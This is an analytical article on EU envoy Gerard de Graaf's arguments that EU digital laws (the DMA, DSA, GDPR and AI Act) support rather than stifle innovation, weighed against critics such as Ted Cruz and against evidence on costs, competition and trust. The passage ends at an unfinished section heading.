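# Gerard de Graaf's reply to the charge that EU regulation stifles AI innovation

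## De Graaf, his office and the complaint he answers

Gerard de Graaf is a Dutch official of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since 1 September 2022 he has been the EU's senior envoy for digital to the United States and head of the EU Office in San Francisco, a small diplomatic post that deals with the technology industry under the EU Delegation in Washington. Part of his work is to answer the complaint, common in Silicon Valley and Washington, that EU technology law, and lately the EU's 2024 AI Act, stifles innovation and keeps products out of Europe.

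De Graaf joined the Commission in 1991 and was a trade counsellor in Washington from 1997 to 2001, according to the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic corps. In his last Brussels job before taking up the post, he was a director in DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital department. He was responsible for the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's two main laws on online platforms. Both won final approval within weeks of his move.

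He still seems to hold the post in December 2026. The office's EEAS page lists him as its head, and EEAS's *President of the European Parliament Roberta Metsola in San Francisco* reports that he opened a public discussion with Metsola on 27 May 2026. That is his latest dated appearance in the role, so he could have left since then, though there is no sign that he has.

De Graaf is therefore an advocate, and two of the laws he defends, the DSA and DMA, are partly his own work. In an August 2023 letter to him, Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the US Senate's commerce committee, called him the "chief architect and head cheerleader" of both (Senate Commerce Committee, 2023). "Chief architect" probably overstates one director's share in laws that the European Parliament and 27 governments went on to amend. Still, few people know the texts as well as de Graaf does, and he has strong professional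 and personal reasons to believe in them. His statements are good evidence of the EU's case but rather weak evidence of the laws' effects. His official biography gives him no comparable part in the AI Act or in the EU's older privacy law, the GDPR, so on those he speaks as a diplomat presenting the EU's position.

### What the office does

In his first month, de Graaf was working from borrowed rooms at the Irish consulate with a team that had just grown from two to four, according to an MLex interview, *EU's Silicon Valley envoy seeks to build new relationship with Big Tech* (2022). Six months later the team had five people, according to Wanat's *Meet the man tasked with opening Silicon Valley to European tech* (2023). Wanat also describes a part of the job that had little to do with regulation, which was courting American investors for European startups because funding rounds of $50 million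 to $100 million were still hard to find in Europe.

In its regulatory work, the office explains EU law and the reasons for it to companies, academics and officials on the West Coast, and reports to Brussels on what they are building and thinking. The most visible part of this work is a series of public talks called "Brussels to the Bay". The EEAS archive of the office's events includes one on the AI Act in December 2023 and one in March 2024 titled "How the DMA Transforms Digital Markets and Boosts Innovation".

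The office does not enforce EU rules; officials in Brussels do. "We are not here to enforce," de Graaf told MLex, and in EU Cyber Direct's *From Westphalia to San Francisco*, an interview from about early 2023, he said the office was "not a sheriff outpost". DG CONNECT enforces the DSA and shares enforcement of the DMA with the Commission's competition department. In 2022 MLex put the planned staff for the two laws at roughly 100. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand access to the most advanced AI models, with an evaluation unit of 36 people, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. By November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

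Cruz did not accept the distinction. He wrote that the EU appeared to have opened the office mainly to establish "a regulatory enforcement bureau on U.S. soil". As evidence, he quoted de Graaf's statement from July 2022 that the role was "to try and facilitate the implementation and the compliance". He asked for the names of visitors and for the office's correspondence with American companies.

Cruz's use of the quotation is fair, but it proves less than he wanted. The office had five people and no power to open a case or impose a fine, so it was not an enforcement bureau, though it did more than provide neutral information. De Graaf told MLex that the negotiations were over and that everyone was now in "compliance mode". He wanted companies to start working out immediately how their engineers would redesign the software, about a year before the rules would have much practical effect. Executives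 heard this from the former head of a directorate that was about to police them, and they can hardly have taken it as background information.

### The four laws

The complaint usually lumps together four laws that bind quite different companies.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018. It gives people rights over their personal data and binds almost any organisation that handles the data of people in the EU, whatever its size or country. National data protection authorities enforce it, so the Commission has less direct control over it than over the other three.

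The DMA is a competition law for the largest digital platforms. It began to apply on 2 May 2023, and the first companies had until March 2024 to comply. It binds only "gatekeepers", which the Commission identifies mainly by market value and number of users. The law lists what they must and must not do. Apple, for instance, has to let iPhone users install apps from outside its App Store.

The DSA deals with illegal content, risk and transparency on online services. It took effect for the largest platforms on 25 August 2023, and preparing them for it was de Graaf's main job in his first year, according to Newsio's *This Dutchman moved to San Francisco a year ago* (2023). Smaller services followed in February 2024. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as disinformation. Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee regard this duty as censorship, according to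 PPC Land's *House committee exposes how EU's DSA targets American political speech*. Their complaint about speech is separate from the one about innovation, although the committee combined the two in the title of a September 2025 hearing, *Europe’s Threat to American Speech and Innovation* (House Judiciary Committee, 2026).

The AI Act began to apply in stages on 2 February 2025, and the EU has since postponed parts of it. Its requirements depend on how risky a use of AI is, and they bind providers anywhere whose AI reaches users in the EU. Since August 2025, the Act has also placed separate duties on makers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build products on.

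A ten-person startup in Lyon has to think about the GDPR and perhaps the AI Act. The DMA imposes no obligations on it, and might even help it if it sells through Apple's or Google's app store.

### Costs, missing products and motives

De Graaf told EU Cyber Direct that if there were no office in California, people would fill the void with myths such as "Europe is killing innovation because they can't compete in technology so they ...". His version of the complaint combines a claim about what the laws do with a claim about why Europe passes them. Critics often add that companies keep products out of Europe. Different people make these claims, and different evidence would settle each one.

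The claim about effects is that compliance costs and unclear rules slow invention. Europeans made its best-known statement in June 2023, when more than 150 executives, including the chief executives of Renault and Siemens and Meta's chief AI scientist, signed an open letter against the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act. Fortune reported that they objected to the draft because it would regulate foundation models (roughly what the final law calls general-purpose models) regardless of their use. They warned that developers would face "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks" and that Europe would end up with "a critical productivity gap". They asked for broad principles and an expert body that could adapt them as the technology changed, rather than for no law at all.

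Two people whom Fortune interviewed disagreed about who would bear the burden. Georg Ringe, a law professor in Hamburg, thought that startups would, since companies like Google have "an armada of lawyers". Francine Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI ethics, thought that the absence of rules was "more likely to stifle innovation", because the companies that build and use AI would then bear the full burden of compliance. The law was still a draft, so neither could point to results, and the letter's claims were also predictions.

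By February 2025 the criticism had grown sharper and was coming from American companies and the American government. GZERO Media's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe* covers the main criticisms. Joel Kaplan of Meta said that the code of practice for general-purpose models, then still in draft, would impose "unworkable and technically infeasible requirements". Kent Walker of Google called it a "step in the wrong direction". On 11 February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that Europe should choose rules that do not "strangle" the AI industry. De Graaf had told EU Cyber Direct two years earlier that the big companies had stopped wishing the DSA and DMA were different, but if so, they had not come to accept the EU's AI rules in the same way.

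The Commission's answer that month came from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, not de Graaf. The Commission had just withdrawn a proposed directive on liability for harm from AI. Virkkunen said it was softening its rules to spur innovation and investment, and denied that American pressure was the reason. Taken at face value, her statement concedes a good deal to the critics, because softer rules can spur innovation only if the stricter ones would have held some of it back.

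Nagrath (2026) has since made the claim specifically about American companies in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Nagrath argues that American companies will bear most of the Act's cost because its heaviest duties fall on high-risk systems and general-purpose models, and American companies supply most of both in Europe. The Act sets stricter duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Of the 12 developers that have probably exceeded that threshold, Nagrath counts 7 American and 1 European.

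Nagrath's other point concerns fines, which can reach 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, so income from unrelated businesses raises the ceiling. Microsoft, for example, had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, with about $13 billion a year coming from AI. Seven percent of its total revenue is $19.7 billion, more than its AI business brings in. However, the 7 percent ceiling applies to practices that the Act bans outright, such as social scoring. For duties on general-purpose models the ceiling is 3 percent, which for Microsoft would still be about $8.5 billion. Nagrath's figures show which companies are exposed, but they do not measure how much innovation has been lost. High maximum fines may well reduce innovation, but showing this requires evidence beyond a table of market shares.

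Nagrath adds that Chinese companies do not face a comparable burden and can spend the savings on catching up with the United States. According to the paper, they avoid the burden because they sell very little in Europe. A Chinese company that won European customers would take on the same duties.

The claim about missing products is narrower and should be easier to check. The executives warned in 2023 of "highly innovative companies moving their activities abroad" and of investors pulling out their money. Ringe expected small firms to "think twice of either doing anything, or doing it in Europe". Kaplan's words are also relevant, since a company that really cannot meet a requirement has to break the law or stay out of the EU. Apple, Meta and other companies have delayed particular features in the EU and cited its laws. It is harder to say what these delays prove, because the companies are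 usually also lobbying against the laws they blame.

The last part of the complaint is that Europe regulates because it cannot compete. This idea is older than any of the three newer laws. According to MLex, Barack Obama suggested in 2015 that commercial rivalry lay behind EU investigations of American technology companies. In 2023, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Blasts FTC for Colluding With EU to Target American Businesses*, Cruz called the DMA and DSA "expressly designed to weaken American companies and boost the EU's revenue", and cited a study that put the DMA's cost to American companies at $22 billion to $50 billion. Scott (2026) notes in *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust* that Donald Trump has accused Brussels of using Silicon Valley as its piggybank.

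Nobody on the European side seriously denies that Europe is behind. An EU envoy says Europe has 12 to 18 months to catch up in AI, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). The dispute is over whether the EU wrote its laws because of that lag. De Graaf told EU Cyber Direct that the rules cover many American companies because those companies are among the biggest, and that European and Chinese ones must comply too. In 2022 he had predicted to MLex that there would be 10 to 15 gatekeepers, including some Chinese companies and a few European ones. The Commission's first list, in September 2023, had six: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Cruz could fairly say that this looks like a law aimed at Americans. But almost any size threshold would produce a similar list in markets that Americans lead, so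 the list doesn't show which explanation is right.

The accusation of protectionism also fits badly with the complaint about costs. If Ringe is right that the AI Act burdens startups most, many of the firms it hurts will be European, which makes it a poor way to protect European industry from Google. The two charges could both be true if Europe is trying to protect its firms and failing. But evidence that the rules hurt small European firms counts, if anything, against the theory that Brussels wrote them to help those firms.

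## 2022 and 2023: the argument from competition

De Graaf's earliest reply was that regulation, in this case the DMA, would increase innovation rather than reduce it. At a conference in about June 2022, before he left Brussels, he said the law would "unleash a lot of innovation". He said "we reject completely out of hand" the idea that regulation must reduce innovation, according to the transcript from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. In September, newly arrived in California, he made the case at Stanford, where he said "We make no apology," according to CEPA, another Washington think tank.

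De Graaf argued that a dominant company has little reason to innovate if rivals can hardly dislodge it, because it "can make a lot of money off of the old mousetrap". Smaller companies that might build a better one have to reach their customers through the dominant company's platform. At the conference, he gave the examples of a small hotel that struggles without Booking.com and a newspaper sold through an app store, whose editor never learns who the readers are and so cannot adapt the paper to them. The platform's owner may also rank its own services first or forbid the hotel to offer a lower price elsewhere.

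The DMA bans such practices and makes gatekeepers share data and let other companies' software work with theirs. Challengers can then reach customers, and gatekeepers have to improve their products or lose business. De Graaf thought ordinary competition law could not achieve this, because digital markets move too fast for regulators who act only after the damage is done.

### Do dominant companies innovate less?

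The mousetrap remark is a version of a point the economist Kenneth Arrow made in 1962. Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a year from its product and could replace it with a better one that would earn 130. It would gain only 30, because it would lose the 100 it already earns from the old product. An outsider with the same invention could gain the whole 130, so it has reason to pay for research the monopolist would skip.

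Joseph Schumpeter had argued the other side in 1942, that large companies with market power can pay for research out of their profits and expect to keep the rewards. The gatekeepers' objection to the DMA relies on those rewards. Anu Bradford's *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) quotes Apple's warning that compulsory interoperability would "stifle the kind of consumer-focused innovation that Apple stands for". Apple has an obvious interest in saying so, but it does have less reason to develop a new iPhone feature if it must open the feature to rival headphone makers and so earns less from it.

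The history of chatbots partly supports each side. Google, a dominant company, used its advertising profits to pay for the research behind modern language models, and its researchers published the design in 2017. OpenAI, a far smaller company, released ChatGPT in November 2022, two months after the Stanford talk. Google released its own chatbot only in March 2023, under pressure from OpenAI, although OpenAI had Microsoft's funding.

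Arrow also assumes that the monopolist faces no threat of entry. If an outsider is about to launch the better product, the monopolist may lose its 100 by waiting, so it has a strong reason to launch first. This probably helps de Graaf, because the DMA is supposed to make that threat credible. But his argument then depends less on dominant companies being lazy than on the DMA letting challengers in.

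### Could the DMA protect the gatekeepers?

Some critics at the time thought the DMA might again lock in the large companies, which had coped well with the GDPR because they deal directly with consumers. Bradford, who broadly supports EU regulation, accepts that the GDPR may have strengthened the largest companies, since smaller ones are less able to bear its costs. De Graaf insisted that the result would be different this time, but CEPA's account of the talk gives no reasons for his confidence.

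The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), its first assessment of the DMA, points out that the law imposes no compliance costs on companies that are not gatekeepers. Unlike the GDPR, the DMA therefore cannot burden a small rival with paperwork that only a large company can afford.

A gatekeeper can still defend its position through the way it complies. In 2022, companies complained that the DMA and DSA listed dos and don'ts with little explanation of how to follow them, according to *EU's digital diplomat to Silicon Valley braces for tech lawsuits* (2022), a Bloomberg interview with de Graaf carried by The Star. He expected them to sue, saying, "We're not naïve." But vagueness can help a gatekeeper, which may choose the reading that opens its platform least. In its review, the Commission criticises approaches that "may delay or limit effective implementation"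 and needlessly cumbersome designs that put users off the alternatives. By April 2026, it had opened seven non-compliance cases and fined Apple and Meta.

The same review contains the best evidence so far that challengers are getting in:

- Makers of alternative browsers report a surge in use since phones began to show users a choice of browser.
- More than 40 companies, mostly small and medium-sized, have built the new data-transfer tools into their services.
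- New app stores have opened.
- Other messaging services, one of them from a small European company, can now exchange messages with WhatsApp.
- Outside developers can make apps that sound an alarm even when the phone is off.

The Commission is assessing its own work here, and it concedes that the DMA has "not yet reached its full potential" and that small firms often don't know what the law offers them. The list supports de Graaf on access. An alarm that rings on a switched-off phone is useful, but it is a modest result compared with the promise to unleash a lot of innovation. The list also doesn't show whether Apple or Google now innovate more than they would have without the DMA, which was the last step of his argument and the hardest to measure.

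### From platforms to AI models

The argument does little to defend the AI Act. It assumes that one company controls the route to customers, as Apple does for iPhone apps. Several companies compete to make the best general-purpose AI models, and a business can switch between them much more easily than an app developer can avoid Apple. The Act's duties also don't depend on market power. A challenger that trains a model past the computation threshold takes on the same duties as the market leader. If those duties are harder for the challenger to meet, concern for competition becomes a reason to oppose the Act.

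De Graaf's reasoning does apply where AI companies need access to a platform, but the relevant laws are the DMA and ordinary competition law. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must open Android to rival AI services and share its search data. It also used competition law against a Meta policy that kept other companies' AI assistants out of WhatsApp, and it is investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers.

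Some supporters of the DMA want it to go further. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, welcomed the law's early effects but called its first review a missed opportunity on AI and cloud computing. Kirkwood (2026) reports in *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* that many of those consulted wanted wider obligations in both areas, and that the Commission will concentrate on enforcing existing ones.

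De Graaf's comparison with banks suits the AI Act better. "Nobody asks whether banks should be regulated," he said at Stanford. He said internet platforms had become just as essential and had to "accept responsibility". In June, he had said that banking regulation inspired the DSA. Under the DSA, the largest platforms, like banks, have to manage the risks they pose to society, and independent auditors inspect their systems at least once a year. The AI Act similarly requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

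But the comparison with bank regulation is a different kind of defence. People accept the burdens of bank regulation because bank failures are so damaging. A new bank needs a licence and a good deal of capital before it can take deposits, so banking is an odd model for anyone who wants challengers to enter a market easily. The comparison can justify the AI Act's burdens if the risks are serious enough, but it gives no reason to think those burdens are small.

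### Half-time

De Graaf blamed distance for the "myth" that Europe regulates because it cannot compete. He told EU Cyber Direct that people on the West Coast look towards the Pacific and think little about the EU. Distance explains some of it, but Bradford quotes an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, who summed up the EU's approach as "if you can't innovate, regulate". The analyst follows the subject professionally, so better information from an office in San Francisco is unlikely to change that view.

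De Graaf does not dispute that Europe is behind. In September 2022 he told MLex that he saw its position as a football match at half-time. Europe was losing "2-0, maybe 3-1" after a first half of social media and online marketplaces, but in the second half it could compete in green technology, mobility, health, fintech, education, audiovisual media and video games. He added that Germans and Dutch can always win a game at the last minute. He did not list AI, which within two months had become the main area of competition, with American companies well ahead.

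He explained the score in March 2023, in the interview with Wanat. He blamed the shortage of large funding rounds and the fact that Europe is "complicated". American investors know the recipe at home, he said: incorporate in Delaware, add some serial entrepreneurs and back them with a lot of money. They kept asking him for the European recipe. He suggested one-stop shops for investors' questions and maps of where each industry is. His office had also run a pilot programme for several startups that already had EU backing. All of them found funding, but the group was small and selected, so the result is weak evidence about European startups in general.

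Regulation is missing from this account, though it may be part of what makes Europe complicated. De Graaf said that investors value predictability, that "the last thing they like is changing conditions", and that Europe offers "no strange surprises". He had a point about the rule of law. But at about the same time he told EU Cyber Direct that more digital legislation was "coming down the pipeline", including the AI Act and the Data Act, and an investor could reasonably regard new laws as changing conditions.

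Bradford makes a fuller case for the same conclusion. European companies account for less than 4 percent of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and American ones for 73 percent. She traces the gap mainly to four causes:

1. The EU's digital market is still fragmented, so companies struggle to grow across borders.
2. Capital markets are underdeveloped.
3. Bankruptcy laws punish failure harshly and so deter founders from taking risks.
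4. Europe has no active policy for attracting foreign talent.

De Graaf's two explanations roughly match her first two, and he said nothing to Wanat about bankruptcy law. Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar at George Washington University, endorses her diagnosis on the blog of his company, TeachPrivacy, and adds that well-subsidised universities and open research also produce innovation. He calls it "magical thinking" to expect AI companies to appear once the EU trims the GDPR and the AI Act.

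The timing supports Bradford's argument. Amazon, Google and Facebook all started between 1994 and 2004, so neither the GDPR nor the DMA can explain why they started in America. But Europe had privacy law before the GDPR. Anupam Chander, a legal scholar whose work Bradford discusses, argues that stricter privacy rules "hobbled internet startups" there while American law shielded new companies from liability. On that view, earlier regulation did help decide the first half.

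Treating capital and regulation as rival explanations is also problematic. Bradford herself notes that investors may price in the cost of complying with the GDPR, which would make it harder for startups to raise money. EU law could then be causing some of the funding shortage that de Graaf describes. Her evidence makes it unlikely that regulation is the main reason Europe trails, but regulation may still have made things somewhat worse, which is all that most of the sensible critics need to show.

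### What executives told him, and the argument in 2026

By August 2023 de Graaf was also citing the companies themselves. One of the things that had surprised him most in Silicon Valley was that chief executives were more comfortable with regulation than their lobbyists suggested, according to the POLITICO Tech podcast episode *The EU diplomat wooing and warning Silicon Valley* (2023). This is plausible, because he had told EU Cyber Direct that the big companies were keen to see the DSA and DMA applied in full to their competitors, and a chief executive may well dislike a rule but welcome its effect on a rival. It is still weak evidence, since executives have good reason to be agreeable to the EU's envoy. Two months earlier, the heads of Renault and Siemens had signed the open letter against the draft AI Act. But they run different kinds of company and were objecting to a different law, so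 de Graaf may have been right about the people he met.

De Graaf was still making the competition argument on 16 January 2026, when his office held a public discussion on opening digital markets. EEAS's *Brussels to the Bay* (2026) describes the discussion as focused on the "pro-innovation effects" of EU policy. De Graaf said that the DMA was meant to create more dynamism and give challengers a fair chance to compete. He emphasized clear and predictable obligations for gatekeepers more than he had in 2022. The panel also included Carlota Reyners, a director in the Commission's competition department, and Aaron Schur, the chief legal officer of the reviews site Yelp, but no gatekeeper. Mike Masnick, who runs the technology news site Techdirt, moderated and asked how AI services might change the situation.

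Schur's presence supported de Graaf's claim at Stanford that many American companies wanted these rules. Yelp depends on search engines to send it visitors, and Schur complained about search results that favour the search company's own services. But he also said that the obligations, which gatekeepers had been under for almost two years, had to produce real market access and not remain formal requirements.

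## 2024 to 2026: trust, legal certainty and the AI Act

In May 2024, just after EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval, de Graaf replied to the critics: "I always say it's bad rules that stifle innovation." He added, "Good rules can actually support innovation and often do" (Miller, 2024, *US states building on EU framework for AI regulation*, MLex).

That is close to a truism, and critics can accept it. It defends the AI Act only if he can also say what makes a rule good. His slides and interviews from that year suggest that a good rule leaves most products alone, lets companies know in advance what they must do, and gives customers a reason to trust what they buy. None of this relies on the competition argument he had made for the DMA.

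### Four products under the Act

De Graaf (2024) explained the scope of the Act in slides for a hearing of the California Assembly's privacy committee on 27 February. The principle was to "govern the use of AI, not the technology as such". He sorted uses into four tiers of risk and gave an example of each:

- A spam filter is minimal risk, and its maker has no duties under the Act.
- A customer service chatbot is limited risk. People must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine.
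- A résumé screener is high risk, because it can cost people a job without anyone being able to find out why. Its maker must manage the risks, use good data, document how the system works and design it so that a person can oversee it.
- A social scoring system, which rewards or punishes people for their behaviour, is an unacceptable risk, and the Act bans it.

He also listed exemptions. The Act does not cover AI developed only for scientific research, systems still in research, testing and development, or systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. An inventor can therefore experiment freely in the laboratory. But the development exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so a startup can't rely on it to try its résumé screener on actual applicants.

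This is a good answer to the claim that the Act regulates all software. De Graaf's slides pointed out that even the Act's definition of AI leaves out Excel's auto-sum and simple autocorrect. Lucilla Sioli, who heads the Commission's AI Office, similarly said in November 2024 that the Act affects few companies, and that those with high-risk products mostly have to document what a serious developer would document anyway (Science|Business, *EU is ‘losing the narrative battle’ over AI Act, says UN adviser*, 2024).

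Hiring, lending, education and medicine, however, are also areas where AI could be especially useful, so a small share of products may account for a large share of the benefits. The principle on de Graaf's slide also does not describe the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which imposes duties based on what a model can do, regardless of how people use it. The executives who signed the 2023 open letter objected to this approach.

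### One rulebook for one market

De Graaf's case for legal certainty predates the AI Act. In 2022, having recently heard that some 17 American states had introduced laws on AI, he told MLex that such fragmentation gave technology companies a reason to want a federal law. They might dislike parts of it, but they would have "one set of rules for one market". He said the same thinking had led the EU to legislate for the whole bloc.

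By May 2024, de Graaf's office had a map of 43 states with AI bills. At a Stanford panel that October, he argued that predictable regulation is good for business and that America's patchwork of state laws could itself stifle innovation. "You can serve 50 million users based on one rule," he said, according to The Stanford Daily's *Leaders in policy and tech call for balanced AI regulation* (2024). The figure is probably a slip for 450 million, roughly the EU's population.

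The argument has some force. The AI Act is a regulation, so the same text applies directly in all 27 member states. Without it, there might well have been 27 national laws. *Empires of Exceptionalism*, a paper from the Brussels free-trade think tank ECIPE, accepts that delay might have fragmented the EU's internal market, whereas California saw no immediate disadvantage in waiting.

The Act can still be applied differently across the EU, because national authorities enforce much of it. Spain created a new agency for this, while Germany and Denmark adapted existing bodies, which raised concerns about uniformity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #60*.

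EU representatives have described the problem in different ways. Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Magnus Brunner, the commissioner for internal affairs, told a San Francisco conference that the Act's guardrails build trust, and contrasted them with America's state-by-state approach. The following week another commissioner, Michael McGrath, spoke at one of de Graaf's "Brussels to the Bay" events. The EU Office in San Francisco wrote afterwards that the American patchwork "mirrors the EU's own challenge of fragmentation across 27 Member States". The office's comparison is more candid than the one-rule argument and probably more accurate.

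A single rule also leaves companies with less choice. An American startup that dislikes Colorado's AI law can begin in Texas, but a startup in the EU cannot look for a country with a lighter version of the Act, because there is only one version. Uniformity is very valuable if the rule is reasonable, but it makes a mistake in the rule more harmful.

### California and the export of EU rules

De Graaf also wanted American states to move towards the EU's approach, so that companies would not face different rules everywhere. The first step was a shared definition of AI, because with very different definitions, he told KQED, "convergence or harmonization is almost impossible". If California had counted ordinary spreadsheets as AI, for example, a company would have had to classify its products twice, once for California and once for the EU.

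The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. This closely follows the definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. De Graaf's office worked on how to define AI with two California legislators, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Tom Umberg. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed Bauer-Kahan's bill AB 2885, which put a very similar definition into state law. This may be the most lasting result of the cooperation, although California could have taken the wording directly from the OECD.

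De Graaf also advised on three larger bills:

- Bauer-Kahan's AB 2930 aimed to prevent discrimination by automated decision systems.
- Scott Wiener's SB 1047 required safeguards against catastrophic harm from the most expensive models.
- Buffy Wicks's AB 3211 required watermarks on AI-generated images and videos.

He told KQED that together they covered "70%–80% of what we cover in the AI Act", and he told Miller about 80 percent. He did not explain how he had counted, and the figure looks high. AB 2930, for instance, left out police use of AI, which the Act covers.

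All three bills passed their first chamber in May 2024, and none became law. AB 2930 and AB 3211 stalled in the state Senate at the end of August. SB 1047 passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate again by 30 to 9, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

Newsom's main objection was that SB 1047 singled out the largest models whether or not they were used in high-risk settings. De Graaf had told Californians in his own slide to regulate uses of AI, not the technology itself. By that standard SB 1047 was flawed, and so is the part of the AI Act that sets stricter duties for models above a threshold of computing power. One can defend such thresholds because a model capable of catastrophic harm may be dangerous whatever its makers intend it for. But this argument justifies regulation by the size of the risk, so it is inconsistent with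 the claim that the Act regulates only uses.

Newsom signed a lighter successor, SB 53, in September 2025, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. De Graaf's office held a panel on the new law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, according to EEAS.

De Graaf had overstated the likeness between American and European policy before. In about early 2023 he told EU Cyber Direct that the American AI Bill of Rights was a "carbon copy" of the AI Act, except that it was voluntary. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, published in October 2022, sets out five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative. Several of these have counterparts in the Act. But the Blueprint has no risk tiers, no list of banned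 practices and no conformity checks before a product goes on sale, and the Act gives people no general right to choose a human instead of an automated system. The one difference de Graaf acknowledged is also what the Act's critics object to, since companies can be fined for breaking the Act but not for ignoring the Blueprint.

Some American critics objected to the cooperation itself. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2023), Cruz said the office was reportedly meeting lawmakers from "liberal, regulation-happy states" because Congress would not copy Europe's policies. A week later, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Welcome to the EU-California Anti-Tech Alliance* (2023) described an "unsettling collaboration". After SB 1047 passed, the R Street Institute's *Eurocrats plot to hobble US AI leadership on our own shores* said the bill would strengthen the EU's position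 and urged Congress to override both Brussels and Sacramento.

Critics are right that the office exports EU rules, but it does so openly. Its website lists promoting the EU's "digital policies and regulations" among its purposes, and de Graaf testified in Sacramento that the EU wants to set the global standard for AI regulation. By May 2024, he or other EU officials had visited Sacramento at least six times in two months. That September, Euractiv introduced a podcast episode with de Graaf by describing the Commission's work with California legislators as "direct" and "intensive". He called it a "two-way street". This kind of influence is ordinary diplomacy, and California's legislators voted on their own bills.

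Whether exporting the rules does harm depends on whether the rules are good, and the critics mostly assume they are not. Their remedy also resembles de Graaf's argument, because a federal law that overrode the states would give companies one set of rules for one market, though with far fewer requirements.

A better objection is that if good rules helped European companies compete, Europe would have little reason to want California to adopt them too. De Graaf would presumably answer that a company selling in both places saves money when the rules match. Some experts made that argument for SB 1047, according to the Future of Life Institute. It is plausible, but matching rules only reduce the cost of complying, and a company would save more if it had no rules to comply with.

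### Overlap and cost

Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, raised a problem for the certainty argument in his 2024 competitiveness report for the Commission. He called the Act's ambitions "commendable" but warned that it overlaps with the GDPR and may be inconsistent with it. He also warned, as quoted by Science|Business, of "European companies being excluded from early AI innovations because of uncertainty". The maker of a résumé screener, for example, has one AI rulebook for the whole EU market but must also comply with the GDPR, because its product is a high-risk AI system that processes applicants' personal data.

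Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Act at the Commission, calls the framework "rather complex" in Brighteye's *The inside story of the EU's AI Act* and asks whether it may create barriers to entry and adoption. He thinks large corporations may manage, but that compliance costs "could be prohibitive" for startups. His doubts are tentative, and he offers no figures. They still deserve more weight than the usual lobbying, because he knows the text as well as de Graaf knows the DSA and DMA and is criticizing his own work.

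The GDPR, unlike the AI Act, has been in force long enough for researchers to measure its effects. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that launches of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Many of the apps that disappeared probably had few users, but nobody can predict which new apps will succeed, so some of those that were never launched would have been hits.

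This is the strongest evidence against de Graaf's general claim about good rules, since he and other EU officials often present the GDPR as a model. It is a weaker guide to the AI Act. The study relies mainly on comparisons over time, because the GDPR applied to developers everywhere at once, and other things also changed in those years. The GDPR covers almost any app that collects personal data, whereas the Act leaves most AI systems unregulated. The Act will probably affect fewer products, though perhaps each more heavily, because making a high-risk system compliant takes more work than writing a privacy notice.

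### Does regulation create trust?

At Stanford de Graaf said that predictable regulation is good for business because it builds consumer trust. This has a respectable basis in economics, in an argument George Akerlof applied to used cars in 1970. An employer choosing a résumé screener cannot tell from a demonstration whether the product unfairly marks down women. A careful developer has trouble proving that its product is better, and a careless one can undercut it, so the employer may buy neither. If the law makes every seller test its product and document the results, the employer can buy with less fear, and the careful developer gains a market.

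Other EU officials made the argument more strongly than de Graaf did. Sioli said in 2024, "You need the regulation to create trust, and that trust will stimulate innovation." In CSIS's *Inside Europe’s AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli*, she calls innovation policy and trust policy "two sides of the same coin". According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, Virkkunen was still arguing in the autumn of 2026 that innovation depends on trust.

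None of them cites a measured effect, and adoption figures don't provide one either. Sioli wanted the share of EU companies using AI to rise from 8 percent in 2023 to three quarters. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, it reached 13.5 percent in 2024 and 20 percent in 2025. This fast growth came before the rules for high-risk systems applied to anyone. Companies might have adopted AI because they expected the rules, but it seems much more likely that they did so because the products got better.

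Some evidence points against the trust argument. Clark Parsons of the European Startup Network told Science|Business that startups moving to San Francisco find it easier to reach early-adopting customers there, in a country he described as having "no touch" regulation. This does not refute the argument, since American buyers differ from European ones in many ways, but it suggests that a lack of regulation is not the main thing holding customers back.

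De Graaf continued to debate the question in public, at CISAC's *Europe and AI* (2025) at Stanford in April 2025 and at the Commonwealth Club's *Beyond the Myth* (2025) that October, where he spoke alongside a Microsoft manager and Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute. The organisers subtitled the October event "How Regulation Fuels Smarter Innovation in an AI World", which goes further than his own claim that good rules "often" support innovation.

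### The Digital Omnibus and the moving deadline

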